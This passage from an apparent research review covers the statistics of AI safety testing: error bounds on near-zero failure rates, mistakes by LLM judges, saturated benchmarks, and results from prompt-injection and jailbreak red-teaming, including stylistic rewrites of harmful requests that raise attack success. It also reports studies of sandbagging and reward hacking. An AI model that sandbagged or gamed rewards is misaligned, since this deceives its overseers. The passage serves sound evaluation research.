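Public test sets are too small to confirm the lower rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight, seven of which have at least 299 prompts. The largest has only 2,100, so even a perfect score on it leaves an upper limit of 0.14% on the true rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 59% chance on AdvBench, which has 520. Anthropic's result of 0 in 129 leaves an upper limit of about 2.3%, if the 129 cases were independent.

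A reported rate of 0% may not mean that nothing failed. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a zero reported without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish the exact number of failures. If a developer rounds to whole percentages, four failures in 1,000 become 0%.

The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose a model produces no harmful outputs in 300 trials, and a developer uses the 1% upper limit to predict 10,000 harmful outputs per million harmful requests. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely gives an average rate of 0.33%, or about 3,300 harmful outputs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations like this one, and recommends using what is already known about the rate.

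Comparing two methods by their upper limits is misleading. If method A has no failures in 300 trials and method B has none in 3,000, the rule of three gives upper limits of 1% and 0.1%, but the tenfold difference comes entirely from the number of trials. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions against using the rule to compare medical interventions because it can lead to incoherent assessments.

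### Two failures against one

To compare two systems, a developer can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their failure rates. If the old system fails a times and the new one b times, each on n prompts, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/a + 1/b − 2/n). The developer goes 1.96 standard errors above and below the log of the ratio, then takes the exponential of both ends to get the interval for the ratio. The table applies this to three tests in which the rate falls from 2% to 1%.

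| Failures, old and new | Prompts per system | New rate as a multiple of the old | 95% interval | Probability that the new system is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 to 5.4 | 69% |
| 20 and 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.24 to 1.06 | 96% |
| 200 and 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.39 to 0.63 | Over 99.9% |

Two failures against one is consistent with anything from a 95% reduction to a fivefold increase. That range is a rough approximation with so few failures, and an exact method gives an even wider one, with the ratio of failure rates between about 0.01 and 9.6. With 20 failures against 10, the range is from a 76% reduction to a 6% increase, so even this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

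The last column uses a Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests. It assumes that, before the test, all failure rates are equally likely for both systems, then calculates the probability that the new system's true rate is lower. If the old system fails twice and the new one fails once, this probability is 69%. A developer might reasonably choose the new system on that basis if it cost nothing extra, but the result is weak support for announcing that the new system halves harmful outputs.

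A few failures can sometimes show that a gain is real without measuring its size precisely. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) redesigned an AI workflow that writes medical reports and attacked both versions. For attacks aimed outside the report, such as attempts to extract patient data, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. The 2.5% represents only three successes, because the other 32 of the 35 successful attacks on the redesign altered the diagnosis instead. The percentages imply about 120 trials per version, with 26 successes before the redesign. That gives a reduction of 88%, with an interval of 63% to 96%.

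The redesign very probably helped against these attacks, but a reader can't tell whether it removed two-thirds of them or nearly all. Kearns grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the data, which he acknowledges is exploratory, and the trials involved only five models. Both are reasons to think the true uncertainty is larger.

### How many cases it takes to detect a halving

Developers can calculate the necessary number of cases before running a test. They have to choose a significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. For two systems tested on separate sets of independent prompts, with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases for each system is about

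n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the numerator is 7.85 × 0.0295 and the denominator is 0.0001, so each system needs about 2,300 cases.

| True rates | Cases per system, 80% power | Expected failures, old and new | Cases per system, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
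| 20% to 10% | 200 | 39 and 20 | 325 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 | 3,800 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 | 38,900 |

The expected number of failures is nearly the same in every row. To detect a halving, a developer needs about 70 failures across the two systems, and finding them takes more prompts when the rates are lower. Larger effects take far fewer prompts to detect. A drop from 2% to 0.2% would take only about 520 per system.

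Miller works through an example with a three-point difference and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. That is sensible for scores in the middle of the scale, but 1,000 questions per system would give only about a 45% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%.

Testing both systems on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Prompts that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of that shared variation, an improvement Miller calls "free". In the best case, where the new system fails only on prompts that the old one also failed, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 780 prompts instead of 2,300 per system. Even a paired test can't show any gain unless the old system fails a minimum number of times.

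A test with the standard 80% power misses one real difference in five. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns studies of whether AI makes people more capable of causing harm, argues for 95% power because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. The same argument applies when a developer checks whether an update has made a model less safe. It is weaker when the developer is testing whether a new safeguard helps, because the dangerous mistake there is to believe in a gain that does not exist. A stricter significance level guards against that mistake.

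The paper also objects to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a small test will seldom find any difference. It recommends an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. This requires many test cases when failure rates are near zero. If two models both fail 1% of the time, showing that their rates are within half a percentage point of each other takes about 6,800 cases per model, at 80% power. A developer who calls two models "on par" after a few hundred prompts usually lacks this evidence.

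### Repeated attempts at one scenario

All of these figures assume independent cases, but repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent. A scenario that exposes a weakness in the model will probably produce several failures, while one that doesn't may produce none. The number of scenarios therefore limits what a developer can conclude, however many times each one is attempted.

In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, for example, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded with extended thinking on, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, the Wilson interval for the attempt success rate would be 0.3% to 0.9%. The Wilson interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios is much wider, at 1% to 31%. If all 2,800 attempts had failed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.11% for the attempt success rate, but the upper limit for the share of vulnerable scenarios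 would still be 19%.

This matters most for claims about scenarios outside the test. A developer who cares only about those 14 scenarios can measure them very precisely with 200 attempts each. Most readers want to know how the model will behave in other scenarios, and for that purpose Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population.

He recommends clustered standard errors, which increase the ordinary standard error when results within a group tend to agree. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. In the computer-use example, it is nearly four times the ordinary one, which gives an interval of −0.5% to about 1.5%. The lower end is negative, which is impossible for a rate, so clustering does not fix the problem near zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered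 standard errors also give intervals that are too narrow on small tests, and that a Bayesian model that allowed each group its own success rate did better.

Repeated attempts at the same request add less information the more strongly their results correlate. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran an automated attack three times on each of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna-7B, a small open model. With no safeguards, the results of two runs had a correlation of 0.62. If each request receives m attempts whose results have a correlation of r, a total of n attempts gives about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. The 300 attempts here are therefore equivalent to about 134 independent ones, and even unlimited attempts at the same 100 requests would be equivalent to only about 161.

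Alotaibi and Ahmed report an attack success rate of 74% without safeguards, with an interval of 69% to 79%. That is the width to expect from 300 independent attempts. Allowing for the correlation would widen it to roughly 67% to 81%, if the 100 requests represent harmful requests in general. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2-7B, which refuses more reliably, the attack succeeded too rarely for them to estimate the correlation precisely. Testers measuring rates near the floor will often have this problem and may have to assume a correlation based on earlier tests.

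Repeated attempts still help, up to a point. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Readers should check what a denominator counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* selected one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers for its audit, and the denominators differed. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent trials in the rule of three.

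### When the judge makes mistakes

More cases reduce the effect of chance but don't correct a judge's errors. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true harmful-output rate is p, the measured rate is on average

sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose a judge has s = 0.9 and f = 1%, which would be very good by current standards, and a method lowers the true rate from 2% to 1%.

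| | Old rate | New rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2% | 1% | −50% |
| Judge's flags | 2.78% | 1.89% | −32% |
| Flags that are correct | 1.8% | 0.9% | −50% |
| Judge's flags if f is 2% on the new model only | 2.78% | 2.88% | +4% |

As with AILuminate's grades, false positives distort the ratio much more than the difference. Based on the judge's flags, the relative reduction is 32% instead of 50%, while the absolute reduction is 0.89 percentage points instead of 1. Fewer than half of the flags on the new model's outputs are correct.

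The simplest remedy near zero is for people to read every flagged output, or about 189 in a test of 10,000 outputs from the new model. Removing the false positives leaves rates of 1.8% and 0.9%, which restores the 50% reduction. Both rates are still a tenth too low because the judge misses some harmful outputs, but their ratio is right if it misses the same share from both models.

False positives can also make the wrong method look best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines tests that count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, an attack that produces 100 independent harmless outputs has a 63% chance of being counted as successful. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest measured success rate ranked last after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's flags that were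 correct. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

**The standard correction.** If a developer knows s and f, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

For the new model this is (1.89% − 1%) / 0.89, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for language-model judges. Developers have to estimate s and f by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of outputs.

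When the measured rate is near zero, the correction subtracts two small, similar numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate f can greatly change the result. Suppose people label 500 harmless outputs and find that the judge flagged five. The estimate of f is 1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.3%. A measured rate of 1.89% then corresponds to a true rate of 1.6% if f is at the lower end of that interval, and to an impossible −0.5% if f is at the upper end.

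The relative reduction is just as unstable. With measured rates of 2.78% and 1.89%, the corrected reduction is 38% if the judge's false-positive rate f is 0.43%, and 91% if f is 1.8%. The absolute reduction is about one percentage point either way. A developer who is unsure of f can therefore trust the absolute reduction more than the relative one, at least if f is the same for both models.

Running a larger test barely helps. In Lee and colleagues' variance formula, uncertainty about f has a weight of (1 − p)² and uncertainty about s has a weight of p², which are 0.98 and 0.0001 at a true rate of 1%. With 10,000 test outputs and human labels for 500 harmful and 500 harmless ones, the corrected rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.52 percentage points. Increasing the test to a million outputs would lower that only to 0.50, but labelling 5,000 harmless outputs instead of 500 would lower it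 to 0.22. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more of whichever type of output contributes more uncertainty. Near zero, that will nearly always be the harmless outputs.

A false-positive rate can be above zero even when no false positives have been observed. *The First Positive* applies the rule of three to a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 uses and finds that the rate could still be as high as 3 in 13,000. Because the condition was rare, the share of positive results that were correct could be anywhere from 1.7% to 100%.

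**Setting a threshold instead.** *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark rather than the measured rate. To show that a true rate is below 1% with the judge above, a developer would check whether the measured rate is below 1% + 0.89 × 1%, or 1.89%. This avoids negative estimates, but the judge's errors still make very low rates hard to establish. For a true rate below 0.1%, the pass mark would be 1.089%, while a model with no harmful outputs would have a measured rate of 1%. Distinguishing the two with 80% probability would take about 80,000 cases, even if the developer knew s and f exactly. With a perfect judge, 3,000 cases with no harmful outputs would be enough.

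A judge can reverse a result if its error rate differs between models. In the last row of the earlier table, the judge's false-positive rate is 1% on the old model and 2% on the new one, so the measured harmful-output rate rises even though the true rate has halved. Applying the same correction to both models would not fix this.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions, using language models to judge whether the answers were correct. One judge's value of s − f, a summary of its quality, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The judges assessed accuracy rather than harm, and performed far worse than one would hope for in a safety test, but the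 arithmetic is the same. Fiedler advises developers to estimate s − f separately for each model and report both values with their intervals. Low values, or a clear difference between the two, mean a corrected comparison is probably unreliable.

*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that process speech, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The paper concludes that its measured attack success rates are upper bounds and that it has probably understated its improvement. This common defence of imperfect judges holds if the judge makes similar mistakes with and without the method. But the judge tended to flag safe responses because of the topics they mentioned, so a method that changes how a model words its refusals could also change the false-positive rate.

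A language model acting as a judge may refuse to assess a harmful response. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the judge refused to assess 240 of 8,003 responses. The refusals were most common where attacks had succeeded, and a second judge from another developer labelled 167 of the 240 responses as harmful. Counting the refusals as safe outputs would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for every defence except a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts and responses. The guard model had stopped nearly all of the attacks before the judge saw anything, so no refusals affected its score.

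The error would therefore have affected the baseline much more than the best defence. The guard model lowered attack success from 74% to 3%. Counting refusals as safe would have lowered the baseline to 66% and shrunk the absolute reduction from 71 points to 63, but the relative reduction would have stayed at about 95%. The error could more easily have misled a developer comparing two of the weaker defences, because 7 to 9 points is nearly as large as the gap between the second-best defence, at 65%, and no defence.

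The judge was also inconsistent. When the researchers sent it the same prompt twice, at a setting meant to remove randomness, it changed its harmful-or-harmless label in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs. So they judged each distinct response five times and took the majority label. One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, and called 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Most of the 618 were difficult cases for the main judge, so the gap would be smaller across the whole test. But the gap suggests that a majority vote can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

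## Deciding when a benchmark no longer separates safety methods

Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark may have too few failures left to show that one safety method is better than another. A tester can often find this out before trying a new method by counting the old method's failures.

### Counting the failures that are left

When a tester runs the same prompts on a model with and without a new defence, only the discordant cases, the prompts on which exactly one version fails, help show which version is better. If the defence made no difference, each discordant case would be equally likely to favour either version. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability of getting a split at least as lopsided as the observed one under that assumption.

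If all n discordant cases favour the defence, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 0.063 for five cases and 0.031 for six, so at least six are needed to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. A defence can only fix prompts on which the undefended model failed. If it failed on only five, even a perfect defence can't produce a significant gain, whether the benchmark has 100 prompts or 10,000.

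The requirement rises if the defended model also fails on prompts that the undefended model passed. This can happen by chance, since many models give different answers when a tester repeats a prompt.

| New failures with the defence | Old failures it must remove | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |

A one-sided test would need five cases instead of six, but the tester would have to decide in advance to ignore any sign that the defence makes the model worse, which is hard to justify in safety work.

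The same arithmetic helps in choosing the number of prompts. If the undefended model fails on 1% of prompts, a 600-prompt test produces six failures on average, but has only about a 55% chance of producing six or more. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 790 prompts, assuming the defence is perfect.

Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 can't separate safety methods when results are counted by scenario, because all the successful attacks were in one scenario. Even a perfect safeguard would have produced only one discordant scenario, and the minimum is six.

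### A large pooled gain that says little about one model

Results from September 2026 include cases where a safety method had many failures to remove and cases where it had almost none. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes safety harnesses for AI agents. A harness is software around a model that can give it safety instructions and block its actions. The system writes a separate harness for each combination of model and domain. The researchers tested five models in three domains (file management, finance and telecoms customer service). They ran 70 attacks on each of the 15 combinations, trying every attack with and without the harness.

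Over all 1,050 attacks, successes fell from 479 to 105. The harnesses stopped 385 attacks that had succeeded before, while 11 attacks succeeded only with a harness in place. The gain was significant in 13 of the 15 combinations. Both exceptions involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that resisted attacks best without a harness.

| Model and domain | Successful attacks out of 70, before and after | Removed and added | p-value |
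|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, file management | 7 and 0 | 7 and 0 | 0.016 |
| Sonnet 4.6, finance | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |
| Sonnet 4.6, telecoms | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 |
| GLM-5, finance | 15 and 7 | 10 and 2 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, telecoms | 51 and 1 | 50 and 0 | Below 0.001 |

No harness could have produced a significant gain for Sonnet in finance or telecoms. Even a perfect one would have prevented only two successful attacks in finance (p = 0.5) and one in telecoms (p = 1). At these rates, the researchers would have needed about 210 finance attacks and 420 telecoms attacks just to expect six successes in each. In file management, the harness's perfect score was a significant gain, but it would not have been if two fewer attacks had succeeded against the undefended model.

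The pooled p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸, but only 9 of the 385 removed successes came from Sonnet, the strongest model. The pooled result is therefore overwhelming evidence that the harnesses help the weaker models, but very limited evidence about Sonnet. Li and colleagues publish the results for each combination, which makes this easy to see. They also note that their tests don't account for randomness in the search that writes the harnesses, so a second search might produce a harness that works better or worse.

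A similar problem affects the breakdown by risk type. With the harnesses, no attacks succeeded in 28 of the 53 risk types. Seven of those types had no successful attacks without a harness either, so at most 21 of the zeros are improvements. Some types had only five observations, which is too few to show a significant gain even if every undefended attack succeeded.

A benchmark with no failures left can still show how much a defence reduces performance on ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the attack success rate against GLM-5.2 was 0.0% both without any defence and with each of the four defences the researchers tried, so the benchmark gives no evidence that the model needs any of them. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed ranged from 33% with CaMeL, a strict defence, to 79% with the new harness, the same as with no defence.

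Models that start at zero also distort averages. The researchers report that the average attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 27.4% to 0% across three models, one of which, GLM-5.2, was already at zero. The other two started at an average of about 41%, so including GLM-5.2 made the harness look less effective in percentage points.

### Comparing the detectable difference with the real ones

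If enough failures remain, the tester can calculate the smallest difference the benchmark would reliably detect and compare it with the differences safety methods usually produce. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts and an old method has a harmful-output rate of 2%. If the tester uses separate prompts for each system, a new method has to lower the rate to about 0.6% to have an 80% chance of showing a significant gain. If recent methods have differed by only half a percentage point, this benchmark is too small to rank them. Adding more prompts of the same kind might fix that without the need for a harder benchmark.

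Akhtar and colleagues used a similar comparison to find that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 29 saturated benchmarks, 14 scored at least 0.9, which they call very high.

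The standard error in this index is much larger than usual because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of test items, n, with its square root. They do this because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise look unsaturated just from their size. The substitution can change whether a safety benchmark counts as saturated. Suppose that on 400 prompts the best model is harmless 99.5% of the time and the fifth-best 98.5%. With the square root, the standard error of the gap is 3.1 percentage points and the index is 0.90, or very high saturation. With all 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.7 points and the index is 0.13, or low saturation.

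When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better suited to comparing benchmarks than to deciding whether to retire a particular one. In the 400-prompt example, the raw counts are more useful than either version of the index. The best model failed on two prompts and the other on six. If those two were among the six, the models would differ on only four prompts, too few for a significant difference.

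The index also treats the best observed score as the highest possible score. Five models that all scored about 50% would get a high index even though half the test remained unsolved. A tester should also check the failure rate, since a tie at 50% may reflect a shared weakness or a noisy test.

A benchmark's age is a poor reason to retire it. In the same study, 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated, though this is partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

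### Checking whether the ranking survives different prompts

Sometimes a ranking depends on a few prompts. A tester can check for this with a method called the bootstrap. For a benchmark of 100 prompts, the tester draws 100 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester ranks the systems on this sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and counts how often each pair of systems keeps its order.

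If one system fails on two prompts out of 100 and another fails on one different prompt, the second system stays ahead in about 61% of samples. The two tie in 21%, and the order reverses in 18%. If the systems instead fail on 20 and 10 prompts out of 1,000, again with no overlap, the second system stays ahead in about 96% of samples.

When failure rates are near zero, resampling the prompts can make a difference between systems look much more certain than it is, because resampling never creates a failure on a prompt that the system passed. If one system fails on three prompts out of 100 and the other on none, the second comes out ahead in 95% of resamples and ties in the rest. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25 for the same data. Testers should therefore first count the prompts on which only one system fails, and use resampling only when each system has dozens of failures.

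Resampling can also help a tester discard clearly bad methods with little testing. During their search, Li and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from the early results for each candidate harness and compared its score (the share of ordinary tasks completed minus the attack success rate) with the score for no defence. They dropped a candidate only if they were 95% confident that it was more than ten points worse, which is much easier to judge than which of two good harnesses is better.

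### Why easy prompts carry so little information

A benchmark with thousands of prompts may still provide very little information about the systems a tester wants to compare. Item response theory, a set of methods used for exams such as the GRE, explains why. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this to safe and unsafe responses. In its model, the probability of a safe response is

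P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's underlying safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. When θ equals b, the chance of a safe response is 50%.

How much a prompt helps to estimate θ depends on two things. One is how fast P changes as θ changes. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), which is nearly zero when almost every response is safe. The other is the noise in a single yes-or-no result, whose variance is P(1 − P). Statisticians define the information in a prompt as the square of the slope divided by the variance:

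a²P²(1 − P)² / P(1 − P) = a²P(1 − P).

The standard error of the estimate of θ is about one divided by the square root of the total information, which is the sum of the information from separate prompts. The table shows how many prompts are needed for a standard error of 0.5 when a is 1.

| Chance of a safe response | Information per prompt | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.09 | About 45 |
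| 99% | 0.0099 | About 400 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | About 4,000 |

One prompt that a model handles safely half the time is about as informative as 25 prompts that it handles safely 99% of the time, or 250 that it handles safely 99.9% of the time. These rates have to come from the systems being compared, because a prompt may be very informative about a weak model and almost useless for a strong one.

A prompt that is far too easy provides little information, even if its discrimination is high. If θ is three units above b, a prompt with a = 1 has an information value of 0.045, while a prompt with a = 3 has only 0.001. The high-discrimination prompt separates models sharply near its own difficulty but hardly at all elsewhere.

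Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found much redundancy in safety benchmarks. They ran 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks. Three main traits, which they interpret as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models. They then chose 25 questions for each trait. These short tests used less than 2% of the questions, but gave estimates within about 5% of a standard deviation of those from the full set.

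Short tests of this kind take little compute to run, but they don't solve floor effects, because questions that separate 192 models of widely varying safety may not separate the safest three. The researchers chose the questions using a particular group of models and warn that future models will need a new calibration.

Two systems with the same score can also behave quite differently. Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models with matching abilities that a 40-question test could not tell apart, yet the models in a typical pair gave different results on about 1,050 questions. A tester who finds a tie should read the prompts where the systems' results differ before concluding that they are equally safe. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, ranked models in nearly the same order, so a tie on one would probably reappear on the other.

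### Four benchmarks that Stanford marks as saturated

The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* collects responses to individual test items from 270 AI benchmarks. It marks HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest and Anthropic Red Team as saturated. The data for all four come from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by another Stanford group, and cover 81 models.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What it tests | How HELM Safety differs from the original |
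|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | Refusing harmful requests | Sends plain requests, without the original's 16 attack methods |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Safe responses to blunt requests about severe harms | Uses no system prompt, where the original tried two conditions |
| XSTest | 450 | Answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and refusing unsafe lookalikes | Uses different scoring, where the original had a four-level scale |
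| Anthropic Red Team | 995 | Refusing requests from human attackers | Reuses old transcripts, where the original recorded attacks on Anthropic's own models |

The pages for these benchmarks give the label only as "Yes" and don't state the rule for assigning it, so readers can't check how close the scores had to be or how many models the lab compared. The HarmBench page includes an item-response analysis with every prompt's discrimination fixed at 1. One of the 81 models got the same result on all 400 prompts, so the analysis could not give a finite estimate of its ability (θ). If a model never fails, a higher θ always fits its results a little better, for the same reason that log-odds are undefined at a rate of zero.

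Only one model did this, so HarmBench can probably still separate many of the other 80, and the label makes more sense as a description of the leading models. By contrast, the lab marks MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, as not saturated, using 150 models from an older leaderboard, even though frontier models now answer more than 90% of its questions correctly. The choice of models may explain the difference, but without the lab's rule this is a guess.

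The "saturated" label on HarmBench applies to an easier version that leaves out the original test's attacks, so a developer can't use the label to dismiss a result from the original.

### Saturation depends on who is in the comparison

Gray Swan's hazard tracker shows how much the choice of systems can matter. iAfrica reported in December 2026 that attackers using prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the most vulnerable model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

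If these are the true rates, ten scenarios would nearly always be enough to show that Argon is more resistant than Nemotron. Showing that Argon is more resistant than Carbon, however, would take about 92,000 separate scenarios for each model, at 80% power.

The tracker's results on reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task, have a similar spread. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One complete failure in 25 scenarios would be 4%, so the 0.8% must be an average over repeated runs or partial scores. A developer trying to reduce reward hacking would have plenty of failures to work with in Gemini 3.8 Flash but very few in Astra.

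Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that a company planning to host an open-weight model wants to know whether the model behaves reasonably by default. The tracker can help that company avoid a model that attackers nearly always compromise. Google can't use it to tell whether a small change to Argon's defences worked, unless the tracker includes far more scenarios than such tests usually do.

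### How OpenAI and Anthropic retired their tests

OpenAI stopped using its standard set of disallowed requests in August 2025 because the set no longer showed small improvements between OpenAI's models. This is a reasonable basis for a developer's decision, but the set might still have separated those models from much weaker ones.

In 2026, Anthropic retired Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The benchmark uses attacks from a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Before retiring the benchmark, Anthropic reported results on it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat dates to 28 May 2026.

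A fixed set of successful attacks tends to become less useful as developers train newer models to resist similar attacks. This can happen even if a skilled attacker could still find new attacks that work, so retiring such a benchmark is weak evidence that prompt injection has become less of a problem. Both companies turned to harder tests.

Retiring a test also deprives outsiders of a series of results for comparing new models with old ones. Dropping a test just after a bad result can also look suspicious. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators set rules for revising or retiring a benchmark when they design it. For a safety test, one such rule could be to stop using it as evidence of improvement once two successive model releases each fail on fewer than six prompts.

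### Keeping an exhausted test to catch regressions

Developers may have good reason to keep a saturated test, because it can still reveal when an update makes a model less safe. Even when a model has no failures left to eliminate, its failure rate can rise substantially. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter, though it is less reliable for ranking systems that are close together.

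Item response theory also supports this use. Models nearly always pass an easy prompt, so the result usually barely changes the estimate of a model's safety, but a failure changes it a great deal. Rivera and colleagues used surprising failures to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They prompted models to underperform only on certain kinds of question or in response to a trigger, then looked for patterns that did not fit each model's overall ability, such as failing easy questions while passing harder ones. They caught 90% of the sandbagging limited to certain kinds of question and 97% of the triggered sandbagging, with a false-positive rate of 10%. Models trained to underperform, rather than prompted to, would probably be harder to catch.

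A saturated test would catch a badly broken safeguard but would usually miss a modest decline. Suppose the old version of a model had no failures on 400 prompts. If an update raises the true harmful-output rate to 2%, there is about an 81% chance of six or more failures, which is enough for a statistically significant result. If the rate rises to only 0.5%, that chance is less than 2%.

Developers can make the test more sensitive by investigating every failure instead of waiting for six. If the failure rate rose to 0.5%, the test would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one failure. False alarms would also be more common, since a model whose rate stayed at 0.1% would produce at least one failure about a third of the time. But reading a single response and rerunning the prompt takes little work, and missing a real rise could lead developers to release a less safe model.

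The main weakness of this approach is that developers may have trained their models on the same prompts or very similar ones. A model could then keep passing the test while responding less safely to requests the test doesn't include. Developers who keep an old test for this purpose should report it as a pass-or-fail check and leave it out of any average they use to claim an improvement.

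## Checking whether a near-zero score holds on harder tests

A near-zero harmful-output rate describes how a model responded to the prompts in one test. People who quote the rate usually want to know how the model would respond to other prompts, including those from people determined to get around its safeguards. Researchers can check this by keeping the harm the same, making the attack harder to recognise or resist, and measuring again. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did this, and in each, near-zero rates usually rose above 50%.

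### The same requests in different words

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, used a language model to rewrite harmful requests from AILuminate in five styles, each of which hid the harmful goal inside a literary or scholarly exercise. They did not tailor the rewrites to any particular model. They sent the originals and the rewrites to 31 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the 31 also labelled the responses by majority vote.

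The attack success rate was 3.84% on the original requests and 55.75% overall. The paper also gives 55.14% for the rewrites alone, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. The weakest style succeeded 37% of the time and the strongest 65%. Models differed even more than styles, from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

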